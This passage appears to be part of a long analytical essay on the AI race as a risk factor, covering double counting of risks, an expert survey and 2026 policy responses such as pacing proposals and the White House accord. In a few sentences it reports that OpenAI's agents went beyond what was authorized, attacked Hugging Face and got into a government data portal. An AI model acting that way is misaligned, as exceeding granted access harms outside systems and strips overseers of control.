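OpenAI stopped because its agents went beyond what it had authorized. That could also happen to a developer with no rivals, which would have the same reason to pause and less to lose.

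## Counting a risk that also raises other risks

Adding up a list of AI risks can count the same harm twice if the list includes the AI race alongside misuse, accidents and rogue AI, because a race can make all three more likely. Similarly, suppose a road safety agency keeps one tally of deaths involving alcohol and another of deaths involving speed. If a speeding drunk driver kills a pedestrian, the agency should enter the death in both tallies, but adding them together to find out how many people died would count the pedestrian twice.

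### Measuring a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were at its minimum. He took the idea from global health, where researchers sort ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that ruling out such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or more than one percentage point. By his estimates, great-power war could contribute more to existential risk than asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural dangers combined.

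The same calculation works for an AI race. It only compares two totals, so nobody has to decide first whether the race is a source or a factor.

### A worked count

Suppose that without a race, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent through misuse, 1 percent through accidents and 4 percent through rogue AI. A race doubles each of these and adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from harms that only a race produces. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that at most one of these catastrophes happens, so the percentages can be added.

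| Pathway | Without a race | Added by the race | With a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accidents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rogue AI | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Harms that only a race produces | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

By Ord's measure, the race contributes 8 points, because the total would fall from 15 to 7 without it. But if someone lists the race at 8 beside misuse at 4, accidents at 2 and rogue AI at 8, the list adds up to 22. That is 7 too high because the points that the race adds to the other three pathways are counted twice, once under the race and again under those pathways.

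Listing the race at 1 percent gives the correct total of 15 percent. Ending the race would remove more than half of that total, but a reader who saw "AI race: 1 percent" might conclude that ending it was hardly worthwhile.

Ord's measure also depends on what replaces the race. Rivals might agree to slow down, or one developer might pull so far ahead that the others give up. In the second case, if the remaining developer had a 3 percent chance of becoming a permanent dictator, the total risk would fall only to 10 percent, and the race would contribute 5 percentage points instead of 8.

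### Why contributions can exceed the total

Each figure in the list that adds up to 22 is correct on its own. Eliminating misuse would remove 4 points, eliminating accidents 2, eliminating rogue AI 8, and ending the race 8. They add up to more than 15 because 7 of the points can be prevented in two ways, so the list counts them twice.

Epidemiologists have a standard model for this, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. A disease occurs when a full set of conditions comes together. Rothman called the set a sufficient cause and each condition a component cause. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) repeats his example of an electric light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the on position, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, there is no light, so each is 100 percent responsible for the light, and the five shares add up to 500 percent.

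*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) applies the model to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, some of whom smoke or work with asbestos. Of the 35 who fall ill, 21 do so because of both exposures together, 9 because of smoking without asbestos, and 4 because of asbestos without smoking. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. Both figures are correct, but they add up to more than 35 because each includes the 21 cases caused by both exposures together.

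*Educational note* quotes Rothman's definition of a cause, which covers anything that "initiates or permits" the events leading to the effect. Both the lit match and the dry weather in the forest fire example would qualify. The difference between a risk source and a risk factor may matter for other reasons, but it doesn't change how many fires removing either one would prevent. Wensink and colleagues add that no component is the "most causative cause". If a catastrophe needed both a race and a misaligned AI, there is no further fact about which was really responsible.

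A component's effect also depends on how common the other components are, as Rothman and Greenland point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005). In the worked example, if engineers made rogue AI impossible, ending the race would remove 4 points instead of 8. Researchers therefore cannot measure the race's contribution once and reuse the figure.

The race's effect on other risks may also be hard to see in the data. The disease phenylketonuria requires both a genetic mutation and an amino acid found in food. Wensink and colleagues note that all human diets contain the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who gets the disease, yet doctors treat it by changing the patient's diet. Similarly, if every leading AI developer has rivals, competition can't explain why one has more accidents than another, though it might still be causing accidents at all of them.

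It is also a mistake to subtract the race's share from the total and treat the remainder as all the risk that other work could remove. In the worked example, the race accounts for 8 of the 15 points, but eliminating misuse, accidents and rogue AI would remove 14 points, not 7. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake by readers who learned that the major known risk factors account for about 25 percent of breast cancer and inferred that the other 75 percent has no known cause.

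Ord's measure can miss the harm a race does by bringing a catastrophe forward. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have happened without an exposure, from etiologic cases, which the exposure helped to cause. Suppose a race leads to a rogue AI catastrophe in 2035 that would otherwise have happened in 2060. The race helped to cause the catastrophe, and people lost 25 years, but the total risk for the century is the same with or without the race, so the race's share under Ord's measure is zero.

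### What 272 experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how these problems arise in real estimates. In late 2025 its panel judged the AI Risk Repository's 24 categories in a three-round Delphi study, in which panelists give ratings anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons after each round, and can revise their own.

Competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The 95 percent interval for this average ran from 12.0 to 21.6 percent, but individual experts disagreed much more widely. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their average estimate fell to about 7 percent.

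Yet competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that experts named most often when asked for up to three top concerns. Those five were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. This may be partly because different people answered each question. Everyone could name any risk as a top concern, but experts rated severity only for subjects they said they knew, and 68 said they knew competitive dynamics. It may also be that some experts who worried about a race named a harm it could lead to, such as a cyberattack, instead of the race itself.

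The experts' comments suggest that at least some of them rated competition by its effects on other risks. One updated their scores after concluding that "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", and gave corner-cutting on safety as the first example. Another cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, because they saw competition as a major reason chatbots are designed to keep users engaged. A third expert counted suicides linked to AI assistants under human–computer interaction.

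An expert who rated governance failure called it a direct cause of racing. If weak regulation had allowed the race that led to the leaked model and the blackout in the earlier example, that one disaster could have raised the ratings for governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

The study's supplement describes the 24 categories as mutually exclusive by design, but the main text acknowledges that some overlap or interact. The study also warns against combining the percentages. It did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it describes catastrophes as likely to be correlated.

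The warning is necessary because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and those figures alone add up to 180 percent or more. For the five risks with the highest severity scores, the sum is about 90 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe among those five could be that high if no two of them ever happened together, or as low as 21.5 percent, the figure for dangerous capabilities, if the other four happened only when that one did.

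### What the 16.6 percent can and can't tell us

Nobody knows which quantity the experts were estimating for competitive dynamics. Some may have estimated how much risk a race adds, which would be 8 in the worked example. Others may have counted every catastrophe in which competition played any part, or only those with no other explanation. The repository's definition emphasizes unsafe releases, which suggests one of the broader readings.

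The estimate fell from 16.6 to about 7 percent when the experts imagined sensible measures against AI risks in general, which each expert defined for themselves. They were not imagining the end of a race, so the fall is not the race's contribution in Ord's sense. To measure that contribution, a survey would have to ask for the total risk with a race and without one.

The study's threshold for a catastrophe is also much lower than the one used here. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to things like privacy and democracy. One panelist pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 a year would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. The 16.6 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a race kills a million people by 2030.

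The choice of panel probably pushed the numbers up. Only a fifth of the people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants rated the subjects closest to their own work, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The ranking is less exposed to this problem than the percentages, but a different group of specialists rated each risk, so even the three-way tie for first place deserves some caution.

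The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. The bank's involvement gives less reason to doubt the results than the study's panel and thresholds do. A bank has an interest in how people see financial risks from AI, but no obvious reason to exaggerate a race between AI developers.

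### Three ways to avoid counting twice

One solution is to count each catastrophe only by its final pathway. Chin, who calls the usual groupings of catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective", traces risks from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Counting by pathway gives a correct total as long as each catastrophe has one final pathway. But like the nearest-cause rule, it omits the role of a race that made the company careless with the model.

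A grid keeps that information by recording causes and outcomes separately. The table in the worked example is a small grid, with pathways in the rows and the part added by the race in its own column. Wensink and colleagues recommend a similar division for deaths in nature. They think it can make sense to separate deaths in which a predator played a part from those in which none did. They see no sense in sorting deaths into those caused by predators and those caused by weakness, since a lion may catch an antelope because the antelope is weak.

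Chin uses a version of this approach, describing each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came from one agent or several, so a single entry can have several labels. Slattery and colleagues take a similar approach, with separate taxonomies for causes and domains.

Grids become unwieldy when there are many causes, because each combination of causes needs its own column. Three causes, such as a race, poor management and weak regulation, take eight columns, including one for catastrophes that involve none of them, and ten causes would take 1,024. Somebody also has to estimate every cell, and even the total for rogue AI is mostly guesswork.

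The remaining option is to divide the shared points by a rule. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the best-known such rule in 1953, to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each cause the average amount that cause adds to the total.

The 8 points of rogue AI risk in the worked example have two causes, misalignment and the race. Misalignment alone produces 4 points, the race alone produces none, and the two together produce 8.

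| Order | Misalignment adds | The race adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first | 4 | 4 |
| Race first | 8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 2 |

The shares add up to 8, so nothing is counted twice. If we split misuse and accidents the same way and give the race the 1 point that only it produces, misuse gets 3 points, accidents 1.5, rogue AI 6 and the race 4.5, for a total of 15.

The 4.5 points assigned to the race are useful for dividing blame or a bill, but ending the race would still lower the total by 8 points.

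The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the causes. Suppose an analyst replaces "misalignment" with two causes that must both be present, an AI with the wrong goals and an off switch that fails. The race's share of the 8 points then drops from 2 to about 1.3, although the world is just as dangerous as before. People who wanted a race to look unimportant could shrink its share by splitting the other causes further.

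### Checklists, totals and budgets

Overlap in a checklist is mostly harmless, and it is better than leaving gaps. Suppose a developer's safety team has to ask whether a competitor's launch shortened any tests and whether thieves could steal the model. Both questions may lead to the same unfinished security review, in which case the team has wasted perhaps an hour. If the checklist left out one of the questions, the team might miss the problem.

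Adding up risks that overlap makes the total too high. A government that believed the chance of catastrophe was 22 percent when it was really 15 might accept costs or restrictions it would otherwise reject. It might also lose the public's trust when somebody noticed the mistake.

Setting budgets is harder, because a list of risks with the correct total can still lead to a bad spending decision. Ord suggests that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total. The table applies this rule to a $100 million budget, using the three sets of figures from the worked example.

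| | Race listed at 8 | Race listed at 1 | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | $18 million | $27 million | $20 million |
| Accidents | $9 million | $13 million | $10 million |
| Rogue AI | $36 million | $53 million | $40 million |
| Race | $36 million | $7 million | $30 million |

The list that counts 7 points twice gives the race a little more than its Shapley share. The list with the correct total gives it less than a quarter of that share, because it assigns to the race only the harms that nothing else produces. Removing the double counting this way would therefore correct the total but make the budget worse.

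*A Critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four readers of the book, objects that Ord doesn't justify his rule and that some risks seem easier to reduce than others. The post also asks how to settle a dispute between someone who prioritizes AI because it is the most likely direct cause of extinction and someone who prioritizes nuclear war partly because it would make other catastrophes more likely. Ord's measure partly answers this question because it expresses direct risks and risk factors in the same units, but it doesn't show how much of either a given sum of money would remove.

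A minister also cannot add up the risk reductions that separate teams promise. Suppose one team offers to end the race and another offers to make rogue AI impossible, and each correctly says that its work alone would remove 8 of the 15 points of risk. Funding both would remove 12 points, not 16, because both teams count the same 4 points. If the race team had already succeeded, the other team would remove only 4 more points, half of what it promised.

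## Measures aimed at competition itself

Some measures reduce hazards that an AI race makes worse but give AI companies no reason to stop racing. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before they ship it. If every seller did this, an extremist group would find it harder to make a virus, whether or not AI companies were racing. Alignment research is another example, since it would be just as useful to a developer with no rivals.

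Alignment research could strengthen the incentive to race. In the two-developer game, rushing ahead alone can be dangerous enough that each developer prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Research that made rushing less dangerous could restore the prisoner's dilemma. It might still be well worth doing, since a race would be less likely to kill anyone, but it wouldn't slow the race down.

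A measure acts on competition if it changes what a developer can gain by getting ahead of its rivals, or what the developer expects those rivals to do. The remedy test identifies measures that do only this. One way to apply it is to imagine that only one developer exists. DNA screening would still protect people, but an agreement among developers to delay their releases by three months would be impossible.

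### Making carelessness expensive

A common legal floor requires every developer to take the same minimum precautions, so a developer that takes them no longer loses customers to one that doesn't. In the two-developer game, the floor lowers the payoff for going fast, as the regulator's fine does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined such a floor in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess a leading model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and before they release it, and outside testers would examine the model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.

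Companies might satisfy such a law only on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. The post also claims that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for Californian law and another that it actually follows. As a partial solution, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

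A national law also doesn't bind foreign rivals. Amodei replies that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead of China and has other ways to stay ahead, such as restricting chip exports.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to others. If going fast carries a 10 percent chance of harm worth 15 on the game's scale, and being careful carries none, a developer that goes fast expects to pay 1.5. Racing alone then brings 2.5, so two careful developers have no reason to cheat. But if both are already going fast, each gets 0.5, and a developer that became careful while the other kept racing would get 0. Liability at this level makes it possible for both to stay careful, but doesn't end a race they have already started.

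A company also can't pay more than it owns. American regulators typically value a life saved at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would come to over $10 trillion. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation before selling shares to the public. A company that would go bankrupt either way has little financial reason to care whether it does $2 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, since insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. Amodei therefore wants liability as well as regulation, so that obeying the rules doesn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

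A legal floor and liability both act on competition, but they would also make a monopolist more careful. That counts in their favour as policies, but it also means they fail the strict form of the remedy test, because someone who had never thought about races could recommend both.

### Changing what second place is worth

A developer that is careful while its rival goes fast gets 0 in the game. Some proposals try to raise that number.

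The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The leading project could then slow down, because OpenAI would be helping it instead of competing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety.

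An obvious weakness of the promise is that OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the rival shared their values, and they would have to decide when they had the most to lose by saying yes. Companies could reduce this problem by naming an outside judge in advance and tying the trigger to test results. Even if the promise worked perfectly, it would leave one project with enormous power and no competitor able to challenge it.

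Competitors can also promise to share very large profits before anyone knows who will win them. Suppose a developer that races alone must give part of its payoff of 4 to the careful one. If it gives up more than 1, it ends up with less than 3, so two careful developers have no reason to cheat. If it gives up more than 2, being careful is better whatever the rival does. These thresholds are the same as for the regulator's fine, but the money goes to the careful developer.

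A promise to share the winner's profits with its rivals is easiest to make early, while any company might still end up receiving the money. Courts must be able to enforce it against a company that may by then be richer than most countries. It also does nothing to restrain competitors who want something other than money, such as military power or the certainty that nobody less careful gets there first. And if the winner shared its profits with the public instead, which seems fairer, second place would be worth no more to a company than before.

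Amodei has tried a different way of rewarding careful companies, which he calls a "race to the top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing from a few candidates. If responsible practices help a company hire good engineers, it loses less by moving slowly.

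Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic pushes its rivals to race faster toward superintelligence in order to get them to adopt safety standards that are still far too low. Amodei's anecdotes are also more about practices that recruits can see and like than about expensive delays.

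### Permission to agree

Competitors that agree to produce less usually break competition law, which is meant to stop them from raising prices together. A court might treat an agreement to train models more slowly the same way. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and according to Infobae he wants the American government to exempt them from antitrust law.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes what developers might do with such permission. When tests reveal a dangerous capability in one company's model, that company pauses, and the others pause related work too. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so it has a reason not to look too hard for dangers. If everyone pauses, it can report what it found without falling behind. In an expert survey that the paper cites, 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that AGI developers should pause if they detect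 sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Permission lets companies make promises and check them, but it doesn't change any payoff by itself, so it helps only if each company would rather be careful when the other is. Suppose the danger of racing alone has lowered its payoff from 4 to 2.5 and left the others unchanged. A developer then does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to be careful too. With the liability in the earlier example, which also lowers the payoff when both race, anything above 50 percent is enough. Liability and permission therefore work better together than separately.

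In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slower race. The leader gains from any agreement that keeps competitors in their current positions. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also fix prices or write standards that newcomers can't afford to meet.

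A government could reduce these dangers by limiting the exemption to safety, giving it an end date and sending an official to the meetings. It would be harder to stop a genuine safety standard from also helping the largest companies. By November Amodei had accepted part of the objection, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Limits that states can check

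Governments could agree to limit how powerful an AI anyone trains, or how quickly. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a site's power use with what its owner reports. The agreement could also require chips to record what kind of work they do. A government that trusted the inspections could keep to the limits without fearing that its rival was secretly racing.

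Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. Suppose two states have agreed to be careful, and each gets a payoff of 3. A state that cheats gets 4 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, the race resumes and both get 2. If *q* is the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating brings 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is more than one half.

The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the better inspections must be to deter it. If a state could use secretly trained AI to dominate the world, and it valued this at 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed seven in eight. This is the most serious difficulty with treaties on superintelligence, because the governments most afraid of losing a race are the ones that value winning so highly. If the other states imposed sanctions that lowered a detected cheater's payoff from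 2 to 0, the necessary chance would fall to seven in ten.

Detection may also get harder over time. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so a limit that covers every dangerous model today might miss some in three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Governments may refuse inspections that could expose military secrets or help a rival copy their companies' methods. Verifying that a chip stayed under a limit without revealing what it computed would address this concern, if engineers could make the technique reliable and hard to tamper with.

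A strict limit would have serious drawbacks even if nobody cheated. It would delay medical and other benefits, hurt companies that have invested heavily in data centres, and require the leading country to give up some of its lead. If chip factories kept working during a pause, developers could have far more computing power when it ended, and progress might jump. Inspectors powerful enough to stop dangerous training everywhere could become dangerous themselves if a government took control of them.

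Amodei suggests a narrower agreement that limits only how fast AI can improve itself. Infobae reports that he compares it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles, and thinks it is at the edge of what is possible. It would be harder to verify how much of a laboratory's research its AI does than it was to count missile silos by satellite. But each side would give up much less than under a halt, so it would be less tempted to cheat.

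### One project, or one clear leader

States could also end a race by replacing their rival projects with a joint one. Researchers from the rival countries would build the most advanced AI together, and their governments would share control of it. Each government would lose much less if the joint project succeeded than if a rival's project did, so none would need to cut corners to be first.

In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, with an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was in place. The same problem could arise with AI, since the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure that other countries had no secret projects.

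A joint project would also concentrate power. It could become careless, as any organization without competitors can, and whoever gained control of it would have no rivals to check them. Voting rules and vetoes would make a takeover harder, but if every government had a veto, the project might be too slow to fix its own safety problems.

The opposite strategy is for one side to widen its lead and spend the extra time on safety. A side with a two-year lead can delay a release by six months and still be ahead. Amodei combines this strategy with his call to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protecting American models from theft and unauthorized copying.

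In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead if it considers losing as bad as a disaster and everyone knows how large the lead is. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. But the model assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A real government might use it to develop weapons, or try to extend a two-year lead to three years because it thinks that would be safer.

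The model also assumes that the follower's behaviour is fixed, but a real rival could respond differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that those racing to AGI prioritise avoiding anything that slows them down and slowing their competitors down. Amodei rejects the first priority but accepts the second, so a rival being slowed down may not see much difference between his approach and racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can be justified only if the other side is certain to race, and that a state can influence whether it does. Chip restrictions could persuade Chinese leaders that they have to race, and preventive war becomes more tempting as the gap grows.

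A wider lead could still give the leader more time if the follower is far behind and can't catch up quickly. It works badly as a long-term plan because it depends on the follower accepting permanent inferiority without an agreement that gives it anything in return.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The statement described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The employees' only request was for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI development.

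*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) presented the letter as a reaction to that dilemma. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as being for slowing down if that ever became necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easier because it didn't commit either of them to slow down. The request was still aimed at competition itself, because a developer with no rivals could slow down whenever it liked, without an international effort.

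Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, all lead sponsors of laws on advanced AI, made a more demanding request on 3 September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the companies to immediately negotiate a shared framework for pacing development and let third parties verify it. They thought the only way to prevent a catastrophe was probably for the companies to slow down together, and that the companies could act faster than governments. They didn't discuss whether competition law would allow such coordination.

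Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) nine days later. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought developers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment. His plan had three steps.

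1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could let rivals trust one another's promises to slow down, so the first step does little about competition unless the second follows. Evaluators would also catch safety failures at a company with no rivals.

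Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow the race to deploy AI but not the race to build it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

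These replies were easy to give, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do. But they show that the leaders of several rival companies were willing to say publicly that they would prefer a slower race, a preference that both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma predict.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Critics of the lead-widening strategy would expect the Global Times's reaction, since Amodei had asked for slower progress and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

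On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

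The accord covers safety practice and barely addresses competition. A developer with no rivals could adopt all four layers unchanged. The signatories also promised to meet and set standards, which could eventually produce a shared minimum. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method. Each auditor reports to the company's own board. Rivals therefore learn very little about whether the company is being careful, and have no new reason to be careful themselves.

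A few days before the accord, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise to "exchange views" but set no limits on development.

The channel could matter in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had with an Australian government data portal. A hotline would let one side explain, but only if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The investor Stephen Wu called these the real questions. The channel acts on rivalry, since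 it would be useless if there were only one state, but it affects how a crisis unfolds and not how fast anyone builds AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI and, according to the US treasury secretary, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough and the US had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

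In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic was trying a 14-day wait on its own and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The length of the wait matters most if AI becomes very fast at building its successors. If a laboratory could produce a new generation every month and made no progress while it waited, a 14-day delay would cut its output from twelve generations a year to about eight, and a 90-day delay to three. If each generation took a year, even a 90-day delay would make little difference. In practice a laboratory could keep working with its older models, so the effect would be smaller. A law would also put a company at less of a disadvantage than Anthropic's own trial, because its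 American rivals would have to wait too.

Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic released two in November, the month it went public. The companies said they meant to slow the pace, not stop.

| Initiative in 2026 | What it asks for or does | Does it act on competition? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Asks for tools to slow development everywhere | Yes, but it is only a request |
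| State legislators' statement (September) | Asks companies for a joint, verifiable pace | Yes, but it is only a request |
| Amodei's first step (September) | Puts evaluators inside companies | Indirectly, by making promises easier to check |
| Amodei's second and third steps (September) | Agreements between companies and between states | Yes, but nobody has concluded one |
| US–China dialogue and channel (September) | Talks and a way to explain incidents | On crises between rivals, not on pace |
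| White House accord (September) | Controls, audits and board oversight | Barely; it concerns safety practice |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period (November) | Slows AI's use in building its successors | Yes, if the law covers every rival, though it would also slow a monopolist |

### What the remedy test shows

Some measures act only on competition between developers. Joint pauses, promises to assist a leading developer, profit-sharing between rivals, permission for them to coordinate and mutual limits on training would all be pointless if there were only one developer. People looking for ways to stop terrorists, prevent accidents or align AI would be unlikely to think of them.

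This is a good reason to give the race its own heading in a plan of action, even if one considers it only a risk factor. In 2026, a government whose plan covered only misuse, accidents and rogue AI could have counted the White House accord as progress on all three, and might not have noticed that the accord left every company as eager to be first as before.

Measures aimed at competition fall into at least two groups, those for companies and those for states, because companies answer to a government and states don't. American legislators could impose a waiting period on American companies next year, but they can't impose one on China. Measures that might work between the two countries depend on inspections that neither government has agreed to. Treating the race as a single problem might lead someone to give up on regulating companies, which is easier, because restraining states looks hopeless.

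Ending the race would also leave much of the risk in place. In the invented count of risks, 7 of the 15 percentage points remained without the race. A well-run agreement to slow down would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but they might still fail. A laboratory could let a pathogen escape even if it was not rushing. People could still hand over decisions to AI because it was convenient, and two armies that had automated their defences to save money could still start a war by accident. If the race ended because one company or state had won, the winner might be more dangerous than the race had been.

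Models that already exist would also remain. If criminals had stolen one during the race, they could keep using it after every developer had agreed to slow down.
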